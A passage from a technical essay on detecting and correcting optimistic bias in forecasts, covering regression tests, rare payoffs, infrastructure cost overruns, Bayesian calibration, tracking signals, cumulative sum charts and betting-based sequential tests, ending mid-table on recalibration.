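The forecasts have to be the predictor in the regression. Suppose each forecast equals the true value plus independent noise, and the true values and the noise each have a variance of 1. Regressing the true values on the forecasts gives a slope of 0.5 and reveals the problem, but regressing the forecasts on the true values gives a slope of 1.

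Mincer and Zarnowitz test $a=0$ and $b=1$ together. Let $S_0$ be the sum of the squared forecast errors and $S_1$ the sum of the squared distances of the outcomes from the fitted line. The test statistic is

$$F=\frac{(S_0-S_1)/2}{S_1/(n-2)}.$$

A large value means that a linear correction would have made the forecasts much more accurate. Pessimism can also produce a large value, so a tester looking for optimism still has to calculate the expected error at the forecast levels where the system acts.

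They also split the mean squared error into three parts:

$$E[e^2]=(E[e])^2+(1-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat U)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}).$$

One set of forecasts in their data, for US gross national product from 1953 to 1963, averaged $459.9 billion, while the actual average was $458.1 billion. The mean error accounted for under 5% of the mean squared error, but the slope was 0.925, and its departure from 1 accounted for 55%. According to the fitted line, a forecast of $560 billion was about $9.5 billion too high and a forecast of $360 billion was about $5.5 billion too low. These figures imply an $F$ of about 6.6, well above the 5% threshold of 4.3.

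Eleven years of data from a growing economy are not enough to show what caused this slope. The high forecasts came mostly in the later years, so the forecasts may have been too extreme throughout, or the forecasters may have become more optimistic. Most of the other forecasts of national product and consumption that Mincer and Zarnowitz examined were too low on average.

### When payoffs are rare

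Suppose an option pays 1,000 with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise pays nothing, and a system correctly forecasts its expected utility as 1. The chance that 100 trials produce no payoff is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. In those records every error is +1, so the mean error is +1, the standard deviation is 0 and the lower limit $L$ is also +1. The test therefore raises a false alarm about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

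The test fails because the sample's standard deviation is useless here. The true standard deviation of an outcome is about 31.6, and using it would put $L$ at about −4.2. An auditor who knows the forecast chances can instead calculate how probable the record would be if those chances were right. The probability of 100 trials with no payoff is 90%, so such a record is hardly evidence of optimism. The probability falls to 5% only after about 3,000 trials without a payoff.

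If the forecaster had mistaken a chance of 1 in 1,000 for 2 in 1,000 and forecast 2, an auditor would need about 10,000 trials to have an 80% chance of noticing the error. Over those trials, the forecast would imply 20 payoffs, but only 10 would occur on average.

If the forecaster gives only the mean, the auditor also needs to know the largest possible payoff. Otherwise no record of zeros can refute a forecast of 1, since the option might have a one-in-a-million chance of yielding a million.

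Medians and sign tests, which statisticians often recommend for data with extreme values, are misleading here. The median outcome is 0, so a forecaster would have to value the option at 0 to get a median error of zero. A sign test compares the numbers of positive and negative errors. The error is positive in 999 trials out of 1,000, so after five trials the test will almost always reject this correct forecast. Dropping outliers is just as harmful, because it removes the payoffs that make the forecast correct.

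Rare losses can hide optimism. Suppose an option usually pays 1 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 999, so its expected utility is 0. A forecast of 1 is too high, yet in about 90% of records of 100 trials, every outcome matches it.

### Outcomes missing from the record

An auditor can apply these tests only to observed outcomes, and a decision system affects which outcomes those are, because the options it rejects have none. If the forecast is of the benefit of acting rather than not acting, even a chosen option provides only one of the two outcomes needed for the comparison. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem in medicine, where nobody can see how a treated patient would have done without treatment.

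A randomised trial lets evaluators estimate the real benefit for patients with the same predicted benefit, as the average outcome of those treated minus the average outcome of those untreated. Pairing individual patients is less reliable, because two people with the same predicted benefit may have different risks without treatment, and the difference between their outcomes then partly reflects that difference in risk.

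A system that learns from its choices also leaves some errors uncorrected. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and offered it as an alternative to the idea that people and organisations avoid risk and change by temperament. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner who keeps using options that seem good and avoids those that seem bad will correct overestimates but not underestimates. Denrell also shows that just using an option less often can have a similar effect.

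For example, suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that it is worth 0 on average. A learner tries it once, takes the result as the estimate, and tries it again only if the estimate is positive. After a first result of −1, the learner stops with an estimate of −1. After a first result of +1, the second trial brings the average to 1 or 0. The learner's final estimate averages

$$0.5\times(-1)+0.25\times1+0.25\times0=-0.25,$$

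which is too pessimistic. But an auditor who examines the second trials will find only forecasts of +1, followed by outcomes that average 0. The record shows optimism even though the learner ends up undervaluing the option on average.

A decision system could learn the outcomes of options it would normally reject by occasionally choosing one at random. This means sometimes taking an option that looks worse, which is feasible when choosing between web pages but not when deciding which dam to build.

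Unfinished cases can also bias an audit. If bad projects take longer or are cancelled, an early audit will include mostly good ones. The auditor should list all the projects approved in a given period and count the cancelled ones, including the money spent on them. If some outcomes are still missing, the auditor can calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases have finished with a mean error of 0.02, and the other 20 all have forecasts of 0.6. The mean error over all 100 will be about −0.06 if the 20 succeed and about +0.14 if they fail, so the finished cases don't settle whether the forecasts were optimistic.

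The method of measuring outcomes can also hide optimism. Suppose a ministry forecasts 100,000 trips on a new line and values each at 10, when passengers would gain only 5 per trip. If 100,000 trips take place and the ministry again values each at 10, the measured error is zero, even though the forecast was twice the true benefit. More data will not reveal the error, because every case has the same fault. Detecting it requires a separate estimate of what a trip is worth.

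### An audit of 2,062 public projects

Flyvbjerg and Bester collected projects from 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They had cost data for 1,603 projects and benefit data for 786, but both for only 327. The table gives their averages. The last column, the cost ratio divided by the benefit ratio, shows roughly how far the forecasts overstated benefits relative to costs.

| Project type | Projects with cost data | Actual / forecast cost | Projects with benefit data | Actual / forecast benefit | Implied overestimate of benefit–cost ratio |
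|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 1.96 | 84 | 0.89 | 120% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.42 | 236% |
| Rail | 264 | 1.40 | 74 | 0.66 | 112% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.81 | 68% |
| Power plants | 100 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.94 | 45% |
| Buildings | 24 | 1.36 | 20 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Bridges | 49 | 1.32 | 26 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 869 | 1.24 | 532 | 0.96 | 29% |

Across all projects, costs averaged 39% above forecast and benefits 6% below. On average, forecasts of both were optimistic for every type of project, and the bias had not shrunk over time. In 80% of projects, extra benefits did not make up for a cost overrun.

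Flyvbjerg and Bester summarise the overestimate of benefit–cost ratios as 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. The averages in the table imply an overestimate of only 29% for roads, which make up more than half of the cost sample. The highest figure, for bus rapid transit, comes from a handful of projects.

The evidence is stronger for costs than for benefits. Flyvbjerg and Bester used the Wilcoxon test, which checks whether the ratios are symmetric around 1. A skewed set of ratios can fail this test even when its mean is 1. If 80% of projects brought 0.9 times the forecast benefit and 20% brought 1.4 times, the forecasts would be unbiased on average, but with 500 such projects the test would almost certainly reject symmetry. The benefit ratios are skewed in this direction, so the very small p-value for roads does not establish that the 4% average shortfall in their benefits is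 real. If the mean cost ratio were 1, skew would put most projects slightly under budget and push the test toward finding underruns, but most projects overran. The 34% shortfall in rail passengers is also too large to dismiss as an effect of skewness.

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that cost–benefit analysis is so misleading that it is "worse than worthless". Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, replies that their data cannot support this. The data cover construction costs and first-year use, but not running costs or wider benefits. The ratio of actual to forecast passengers also does not measure what each trip is worth, because that value cancels out. A project can therefore fall well short of its forecasts and still be worth building.

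Välilä illustrates this with average ratios of actual to forecast values, 1.43 for costs and 0.83 for benefits, which count each type of project equally. Suppose a project has a forecast cost of 100 and forecast benefits of 20 a year for 25 years. At a discount rate of 4%, its forecast net value is about 212. Applying the average ratios reduces this to about 116. If the forecast benefits were only 8 a year, the same ratios would turn a forecast net value of 25 into a loss of about 39.

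In Välilä's simulations, 87.5% of average projects were worth building. But this figure depends on the assumption that forecast first-year benefits lie between 10% and 50% of the construction cost, and Välilä accepts that major infrastructure may well fall below that range. The simulations show that the forecast errors alone do not prove waste, but they cannot establish how common waste is.

### Deception or selection

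Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, show that the optimizer's curse makes even honest forecasts look optimistic. The bias therefore need not point to deliberate misstatement. Flyvbjerg had argued earlier that it did, because honest mistakes would have produced errors spread more evenly around zero.

One simulation estimated the optimistic bias that comes from selecting projects by their forecasts, using 461 road and rail projects that Sweden had considered for its national plan. It treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors to make forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit–cost ratios. The selected projects had cost overruns and benefit overestimates of about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, and about 30% when it was 0.5. Stricter selection increased the bias.

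Selection alone could therefore produce overruns as large as many that auditors have found. But in these simulations cost and benefit forecasts err by similar amounts, whereas Flyvbjerg and Bester found that costs overran by 39% and benefits fell short by only 6%. Selection could explain that gap if cost forecasts were much noisier than benefit forecasts. The lack of improvement over 86 years does not rule out selection either, since selection causes bias for as long as forecasts are noisy.

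Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, tried to measure how much each cause contributes. They studied 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%. The median contract overran by only 4%.

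The final costs of the losing bids are unknown, and leaving those bids out distorts the result. In one of Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulations, 44% of the disappointment came from bias in the estimates, but analyzing only the selected options made all of it look like bias. They therefore used a statistical model to fill in the missing outcomes. They estimated the bias in the bids from 131 contracts with only one bidder, because those involved no selection between bids.

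They attribute 24% of California's overrun to bias in the bids and 67% to selection, and leave 9% unexplained. The 24% figure has a 95% interval from 0 to 45%, and it assumes that a lone bidder's price is as biased as the bids in a contest. The model also treats the errors of rival bids as independent, although all bidders price the same list of quantities drawn up by the department's engineers and so share any errors that list causes. Shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse, so selection may account for less than 67%. The study also concerns choosing a contractor for a road, not deciding whether to build a railway.

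The measured overrun also depends on which forecast is used as the baseline. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed projects in Sweden's national plans from their first inclusion, so that those that stalled were not missed. Projects that moved from early to late planning became 28% more expensive on average. From the final go-ahead to completion, costs rose by only about 7%. Most estimates changed little during planning, and a minority with very large increases pulled up the average.

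Eliasson reports that the Swedish government very rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, even if its cost rises sharply. If the real decision is the one to include the project, the estimate to test is the one available then, which is much more optimistic than the estimate at the official go-ahead. An auditor who tested the later estimate instead would conclude that Swedish forecasts are nearly right.

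Proving deception requires evidence other than forecast errors. Flyvbjerg and Bester mention a case with such evidence, in which executives pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors in South Carolina.

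## Monitoring forecasts as outcomes arrive and setting an alarm

While a system is still making decisions, its operator can record each forecast error as the outcome arrives and set an alarm for when the errors have been too high for too long. A test on a completed record comes too late for such a system. If its forecasts turn optimistic in March and the audit takes place in December, the system will have acted on bad forecasts for nine months.

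### Why the forecasting model cannot supply the alarm

A forecaster who learns from every outcome still needs a separate alarm, as Dawid (1982) shows in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. In his setup, a forecaster states each day the expected value of something that will become known the next day. The forecaster is a coherent Bayesian, so every forecast comes from one probability distribution $\Pi$ over all possible histories, conditioned on what has happened so far. A tester picks some of the days, by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew at the time. Dawid proved that if the tester picks infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome on those days converges to zero with probability 1 under $\Pi$, so the forecaster assigns probability zero to being miscalibrated on them in the long run.

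The proof starts from the fact that each forecast is an expected value under $\Pi$, so that

$$E_\Pi\big[\hat U_t-u_t\mid\text{past}\big]=0.$$

Choosing days on the basis of the past does not change this. The running total of the errors is then a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value. If the outcomes have bounded variance, the total after $n$ chosen days is typically of the order of $\sqrt n$, so the average error shrinks towards zero. Dawid proved this for events such as rain and notes that the proof carries over to other quantities, which would include utilities.

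The forecaster therefore has to dismiss any evidence of miscalibration. Suppose the forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80 of the first 100 temperatures are above their medians. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. Yet the forecaster still gives tomorrow's temperature an even chance of exceeding tomorrow's median, by the definition of a median.

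In another of Dawid's examples, a forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days. After $r$ wet days out of $n$, the forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of days that follow a wet one. The forecasts settle at 50% and look calibrated overall. A tester who checks only the days after rain will find the forecasts 30 percentage points too low, but the forecaster's model gives this pattern probability zero, and no amount of data can change that. A model that allowed for dependence between days would learn the pattern, but it would still give probability one to its own forecasts being calibrated.

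Dawid concludes that people should treat their own distribution as doctors treat a statistical program for medical diagnosis, using it as long as it seems to work and changing or discarding it when its predictions conflict with reality. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, does not find the forecaster's confidence unreasonable. He objects that no finite record determines what happens in the limit, and that a complete $\Pi$ already specifies the response to every record, so the forecaster has no reason to change anything. But Kadane also says that people cannot write down such a distribution. Anyone who works with an approximation needs a way to find out that it has failed.

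Dawid left open whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happened, and so need no checking. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no such prior exists. For any prior, one can construct a world in which the real chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. In Belot's simple version, from *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), it snows exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, so every forecast of 50% or more is at least 50 points too high.

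The dispute then turned to how common such sequences are. Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many of them. Dawid replied that the sequences that defeat every computable forecaster are sparse, because any computable Bayesian gives them a total probability of zero. Belot answered that a typical sequence defeats every computable forecaster if "typical" is defined topologically, without probabilities. Forecasters who randomise can win some versions of the game against nature. These results don't show how often real forecasters fail, and Belot accepts that they pose no special problem for pragmatic statisticians. But they do mean that no choice of prior makes monitoring unnecessary.

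### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

The previous section's test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if it is run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Rerunning it as outcomes arrive raises that rate. An auditor who tests after 100 outcomes and again after 200 has two chances of a false alarm, and the overall rate rises to about 8%. It stays below 10% because the two tests share data. An auditor who tests after every outcome and never stops is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, however good the forecasts are.

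Waiting to test can also hide a bias. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who has updated her model and plans to test it on a year of daily forecasts. If she looks after six months, sees a strong bias and tests immediately, the result is invalid because the data determined the sample size. If she waits for the full year, the bias may have changed direction, and the biases in the two halves may cancel out.

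She could divide the 5% among a fixed number of looks, for instance 0.5% for each of ten. The total false-alarm rate would then be at most 5%, but she would have to choose the number of looks beforehand and stop after the last one.

### Tracking signals

Companies that forecast demand for thousands of stock items needed automatic checks long before anyone applied them to machine learning. In the 1960s Robert Brown and D. W. Trigg developed what forecasters call tracking signals. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, compares two of them. Both divide a measure of accumulated error by the mean absolute deviation, a running average of the size of recent errors, so that one alarm limit can serve items with very different sales:

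$$\mathrm{MAD}_t=\alpha|e_t|+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{MAD}_{t-1}.$$

The smoothing constant $\alpha$, often 0.1, sets how quickly old errors fade. The first signal is the sum of all errors so far, divided by $\mathrm{MAD}_t$. The second, Trigg's, replaces the sum with a running average of the signed errors:

$$T_t=\frac{E_t}{\mathrm{MAD}_t},\qquad E_t=\alpha e_t+(1-\alpha)E_{t-1}.$$

The tracking signal is near 1 when recent errors are all positive and near 0 when they cancel out. Gardner takes its absolute value so that bias in either direction raises the alarm. Someone looking only for optimism would keep the sign and set a limit on the positive side.

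Gardner simulated 1,000 demand series, each with a level that stayed constant for 20 periods and then jumped. The forecasts came from exponential smoothing, which moves each forecast part of the way towards the latest outcome. He set the limits so that each signal would give one false alarm per 100 periods on average. The table shows the average number of periods before an alarm when the signals use $\alpha=0.1$.

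| How far forecasts move towards each outcome | Jump, in standard deviations | Summed errors | Smoothed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 18.1 | 56.9 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 23.7 | 78.8 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The smoothed signal is slow to detect small jumps because the forecasts partly adapt to them. As the errors shrink and older ones lose weight, the signal often falls back before it reaches the limit. A constant bias is easier to detect. If every forecast is too high by half a standard deviation, the smoothed signal settles around 0.56, above the limit of 0.466 that Gardner used for the first three rows.

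The summed signal has the opposite problem, which is hidden in Gardner's set-up because the forecasts come from exponential smoothing. Smoothing changes the forecast by a fixed fraction of each error, so the sum of the errors equals the total change in the forecast divided by that fraction (apart from the sign). While demand stays level, this sum cannot drift far. If a forecaster does not adapt in this way, the errors add up to a random walk. With independent, normally distributed errors and Gardner's limit of about 6.3, a false alarm would then come after roughly 30 periods on average instead of 100.

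Published limits are therefore unreliable outside the conditions they were calculated for. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) reports that the limits then available could give false-alarm rates very different from the stated ones. Using new performance criteria, it also finds that the smoothed signal performs substantially better than the sum, contrary to Gardner. A textbook summary, Baylor University's *Chapter 10*, recommends a limit of 0.5 for the smoothed signal when $\alpha$ is 0.1. For the same $\alpha$, Gardner's limits range from 0.362 to 0.466, depending on how fast the forecasts adapt.

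Even a false alarm may be useful when forecasts are adaptive. *Using false alarms to improve forecast accuracy* (1991) points out that when the signal exceeds its limit though demand has not changed, the forecast is still biased at that moment and will probably stay biased for some time unless someone corrects it.

### The cumulative sum chart

In 1954 E. S. Page had already dealt with the wandering sum by making two changes to it. His chart subtracts an allowance $K$ from each error and never lets the total fall below zero:

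$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-K).$$

The alarm goes off when the total $S_t$ exceeds a limit. $K$ is half the smallest bias that the operator wants to detect quickly, so it is 0.05 for a bias of 0.1. The total then drifts down by 0.05 per step if the forecasts are unbiased and up by 0.05 if the bias is 0.1.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapt the chart to forecasts of yes-or-no events. They generalise a chart that Stefan Steiner and colleagues had built in 2000 for surgical outcomes, which takes account of how ill each patient was. The operator first specifies what miscalibration would look like, for instance that the real odds of success are half of the forecast odds. A forecast of 50% would then mean a real chance of 33%, and a forecast of 90% a real chance of 82%. Each outcome gets a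 score, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

$$W_t=\log\frac{\text{probability of the outcome if the odds are halved}}{\text{probability of the outcome if the forecast is right}}.$$

After a forecast of 50%, a failure scores $\log(0.667/0.5)=0.29$ and a success scores $-0.41$. After a forecast of 90%, a failure scores 0.60 and a success only $-0.10$. Failures therefore count for more when the forecast was confident. If several outcomes arrive in one step, their scores add up. The chart is

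$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t).$$

Resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative keeps a long run of good forecasts from masking later errors. Suppose a forecaster says 50% every time and is well calibrated for 500 outcomes, after which the real odds halve. Without the reset, the total would have fallen to about −29 and would need about 520 more outcomes to get back to zero. With the reset, the total is at or slightly above zero when the odds change.

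The limit has to vary with the forecasts, because a run of forecasts near 0% or 100% moves the chart differently from a run near 50%. At each step, Franck and colleagues simulate 5,000 sets of outcomes, assuming the forecasts are right, and add the resulting scores to simulated charts that have not yet raised an alarm. They set the limit so that only a fraction $\alpha$ of these charts exceed it (this $\alpha$ is a false-alarm rate, not a smoothing constant). The method needs only forecasts and outcomes, so an operator can use it on a neural network without access to the network's internals.

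With $\alpha=0.005$, monitoring of calibrated forecasts should run for about 200 steps on average before a false alarm. In simulations with forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average ranged from 205 to 234 steps across settings. False alarms can still come early. In the setting with the 234-step average, a tenth of the runs had one within 41 steps.

When the real odds were half of the forecast odds, the alarm took 38 steps on average to go off with one outcome per step, and 19 steps with three. With one outcome per step, a tenth of the runs took at least 76 steps. Halving the odds gives these forecasts a mean error of about 0.11. The figures for each setting come from a single random sequence of forecasts, so another sequence would give somewhat different waits.

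Franck and colleagues also run a chart to detect forecasts that are too extreme, which matters for systems that act only on their highest forecasts. When the real log odds were half as far from zero as the forecast log odds, this chart raised the alarm after an average of 28 steps, with one outcome per step.

They tried that chart on a neural network that distinguishes photographs of vehicles from photographs of animals. The network's raw scores were far too extreme, and the chart climbed rapidly. After the scores were adjusted with a correction learned from 2,500 other images, the chart raised no alarm in 7,500 images, with $\alpha$ set to one in 100,000.

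### Betting against the forecasts

A chart with a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per step will eventually give a false alarm. If an alarm leads to an accusation or takes an expensive system out of service, auditors may need a stronger guarantee, which they can get by placing imaginary bets.

The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Before each outcome the auditor chooses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and afterwards multiplies the current capital by

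$$1+\lambda e_t.$$

The errors must lie between −1 and 1, so the capital never becomes negative. It grows when forecasts are too high and shrinks when they are too low. If the forecasts are not optimistic, meaning that the expected error in each round is at most zero given everything that came before, no way of choosing $\lambda$ makes the capital grow on average.

From this it follows that the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Suppose that the auditor stops on reaching 20, or after a million rounds if that comes first. The expected capital on stopping is at most 1. Runs that reached 20 end with at least 20, and the others end with at least 0, so

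$$20\times P(\text{the capital reaches }20)\le 1.$$

The same reasoning works for any number of rounds, so the auditor can check the capital after every outcome and stop at any time. Jean Ville published the general result in 1939, and it replaces 20 with $1/\alpha$ for a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$. Statisticians call this kind of capital an e-value, meaning a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true.

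The auditor can run this test without a rival theory of how the outcomes arise. Dawid's coherent forecaster must regard each of these bets as fair, so a capital of 20 is unlikely under the forecaster's own probabilities. In Belot's snow example, an auditor who bets with $\lambda=1$ on days with a forecast of at least 50% multiplies the capital by at least 1.5 each time and raises the alarm within eight such days.

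Ordinary optimism takes longer to detect. Suppose that the bias is 0.1 and the errors have a variance of 0.25. The mean squared error is then $0.25+0.1^2=0.26$, and the logarithm of the capital grows per round by about

$$0.1\,\lambda-\frac{0.26}{2}\lambda^2.$$

This is highest at $\lambda=0.1/0.26$, or about 0.38, where it equals 0.0192. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so the alarm takes roughly $3.00/0.0192$, or 156 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 125 rounds. The fixed-sample test needed 155 cases for an 80% chance of detecting this bias.

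The auditor doesn't know the bias in advance and may choose $\lambda$ badly. At $\lambda=0.1$ the wait is about 340 rounds. At 0.77, twice the best value, the capital doesn't grow in the long run because the losses are too large. The auditor can instead split the stake equally among several values, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and watch the total. The guarantee still holds, and with this bias the alarm takes at most about 230 rounds on average. Or the auditor can estimate a good bet from past errors, as Arnold and colleagues do in their tests of whole forecast distributions.

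The betting test and the likelihood ratio chart are closely related. For a yes-or-no event with forecast $p$, the likelihood ratio for halved odds is exactly $1+\lambda e$ with $\lambda=1/(2-p)$. With one outcome per step, Franck's chart is therefore the logarithm of a bettor's capital, except that the capital is reset to 1 whenever it falls below 1. These resets make the chart fast, but they also make it keep producing false alarms indefinitely. On the simulated forecasts with halved odds, a bettor who used the same ratios without resets would need roughly 80 outcomes to reach a capital of 20, about twice as many as the chart needed.

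Without the top-up, a betting test can be very slow to detect a bias that starts late. If the forecasts are unbiased for 500 rounds and $\lambda$ stays at 0.38, the capital falls to about 0.0001. A bias of 0.1 that starts then would take around 640 rounds to set off the alarm. An auditor who expects a late bias can keep part of the stake in reserve. Holding back half the stake until round 500 would shorten the delay to about 190 rounds. Since nobody knows when a bias will start, the auditor would in practice divide the reserve into smaller shares with different starting dates.

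### Outcomes that arrive late

So far we have assumed that each outcome arrives before the next forecast is made. But someone who forecasts inflation a year ahead every month makes eleven more forecasts before the first outcome arrives. Forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of economic shocks, so their errors tend to have the same sign even when both forecasts are unbiased. An auditor who bets on one after the other can therefore mistake a single shock for repeated optimism.

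When outcomes are delayed, forecasters also can't be certain of being calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent Bayesian always expects to be calibrated when all earlier outcomes are known. Without that feedback, a forecaster who considers a set of events interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if the forecaster also considers them independent. For example, suppose a ministry values 100 projects at 50 each before any of them has finished, and believes that they will all be worth 70 in a good economy and 30 in a bad one. Its valuations are coherent, but it should expect their average to be either 20 too high or 20 too low.

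*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) uses a method from Arnold and colleagues to deal with the overlap. For twelve-month forecasts, it splits the monthly forecasts into twelve series, one for each calendar month. Within a series, each outcome is known by the time of the next forecast, so the usual betting works. The capital is then averaged across the twelve series.

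Ville's result does not cover this average, because each series has its own timetable. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead, a valid alarm takes the highest capital that each series has reached so far, averages these, and compares the average with

$$\frac{e\,\log h}{\alpha},$$

where $e$ is here Euler's number, 2.718. At $\alpha=0.05$ the threshold rises from 20 for one-month forecasts to about 60 for three-month and 135 for twelve-month ones. Each series also grows only once every $h$ months. In the worked case, with a bias of 0.1, a monitor of twelve-month forecasts would typically need well over a century of monthly data.

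Grob and colleagues tested nine forecasting models on data for the United States, the Euro Area and Switzerland. They recorded the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution, and bet that these percentiles were not evenly spread. This test was not specific to optimism. For comparison, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks the spread once, on the full record.

In several cases the betting test found a problem that the single test on the full record did not. One model's one-month forecasts for the Euro Area passed the full-record test with a p-value of 0.815. But the capital in the betting test, after staying near 1 for most of the period, began to rise sharply in late 2022 and reached about ten million, because the forecast ranges had become too narrow during the inflation surge. For the United States, one-month forecasts from Bayesian vector autoregression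 models also passed the full-record test, although the capital had grown enormously during the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

The betting test also had failures. In the 1990s, American forecasts from the first of these models had ranges that were too wide, and the capital rose to around 10,000. In the early 2000s the ranges became too narrow, and the capital fell because the bets still assumed they were too wide, even though the forecasts had not improved. The test also lost power at longer horizons, and in some cases only the full-record test flagged a problem. That test assumes independent outcomes, but overlapping forecasts violate this assumption, so some of the problems it flagged may not be real.

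Unfinished cases can distort monitoring just as they can distort an audit. If a software agent's failures appear within a day but its successes take a month to confirm, any of the three triggers may raise a false alarm. The operator should score every forecast after the same fixed waiting time, in the order the forecasts were made rather than the order the results arrive.

### Choosing a trigger and a threshold

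The waits in the table are for different kinds of bias, so they are only a rough guide to speed.

| Trigger | False alarms without optimism | Average wait in the cases above | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking signal | One per 100 periods on average at Gardner's limits | 18 periods (summed) or 57 (smoothed) for a jump of half a standard deviation | Errors behave like those used to set the limit |
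| Likelihood ratio chart | A chance of 0.005 at each step | 38 outcomes for halved odds | Independent outcomes, given the forecasts, and a specified kind of miscalibration |
| Betting test with threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 156 outcomes for a bias of 0.1; about 80 for halved odds | Known limits on the size of an error; each bet fixed before its outcome |

The assumptions matter a lot when payoffs are rare. The previous section described an option that paid 1,000 with a chance of 1 in 1,000, so its forecast of 1 was correct. Until the first payoff, every error is +1. With $\alpha=0.1$, Trigg's signal would pass 0.5 after about 11 rounds, even if the mean absolute deviation started at its correct value. A bettor must divide the errors by 999 to keep them between −1 and 1, so each round without a payoff adds at most 0.1% to the capital. The capital would take nearly 3,000 such rounds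 to reach 20, and the probability of a run that long without a payoff is about 5%.

The right alarm limit depends on the losses from delay and from false alarms. On a likelihood ratio chart, raising the limit by 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer. If the true odds are half the forecast odds and one outcome arrives per step, it also delays detection by about 59 steps. Suppose that this kind of optimism sets in once every 2,000 steps, and that each step it goes undetected adds a loss of 1. If investigating a false alarm adds a loss of 5, the lower limit is better, with a total loss of about 81 per 2,000 steps compared with 101 for the higher limit. If investigating one adds a loss of 20, the higher limit is better, with a total of about 114 compared with 209 for the lower limit.

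For betting tests, raising the threshold from 20 to 100 cuts the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% and lengthens the wait in the worked case from 156 rounds to about 240. A company that monitors 1,000 systems and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm among them would need a threshold of 20,000 for each, which would lengthen the wait to about 515 rounds. If it instead used 1,000 charts, each with a false alarm rate of 0.005 per step, it would get about five false alarms at every step.

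Gardner's advice to warehouses follows the same logic. He recommends the summed signal for expensive or fast-selling items, where even a small change in demand requires action. For cheap or slow-selling items he prefers the smoothed signal, because reviewing an alarm about a small change may cost more than the change itself.

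## What happens after an alarm: recalibrating and its risks

An alarm is evidence that recent forecasts have been too high, but it doesn't show why. The operator first has to check the outcome measure and find where the error lies. Then the operator can choose a correction, test it on fresh cases and restart the monitor.

### From the alarm to a diagnosis

A change in how outcomes are measured can look like a change in a forecast's accuracy. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, built a risk score from a 2015 survey of American school students and applied it to four later surveys. The score overestimated the average risk in 2023, but by then the survey had moved from paper to tablets, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 35%. Part of the apparent error may come from changes in who answered and how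 they answered, and an operator who recalibrates to a faulty measure builds its errors into later forecasts.

If the measure is sound, the operator can average the errors separately by forecast level, kind of option and date. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe three changes that can make a working model go wrong:

- In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the chances for each description stay the same. Preciado's controller became more optimistic this way when fast starts became more common.
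- In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the cases with that outcome look the same as before.
- In a concept shift, the same description comes to mean a different chance, for example because a treatment has improved.

A label shift can be corrected exactly because, by Bayes' rule, the odds of every forecast change by the same factor. Guan and his co-authors mention a model that moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. The overall odds of sepsis rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so a forecast of 10% should become 20% and one of 50% should become 69%. After a concept shift, the odds may not all change by the same factor.

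### Four corrections and an example

Suppose that after an alarm, an operator collects 100 new cases, 25 at each of four forecast levels. The table shows the mean outcome at each level and how each of three corrections would change the forecast.

| Forecast | Mean outcome | After subtracting a constant | After fitting an intercept and slope | After an isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
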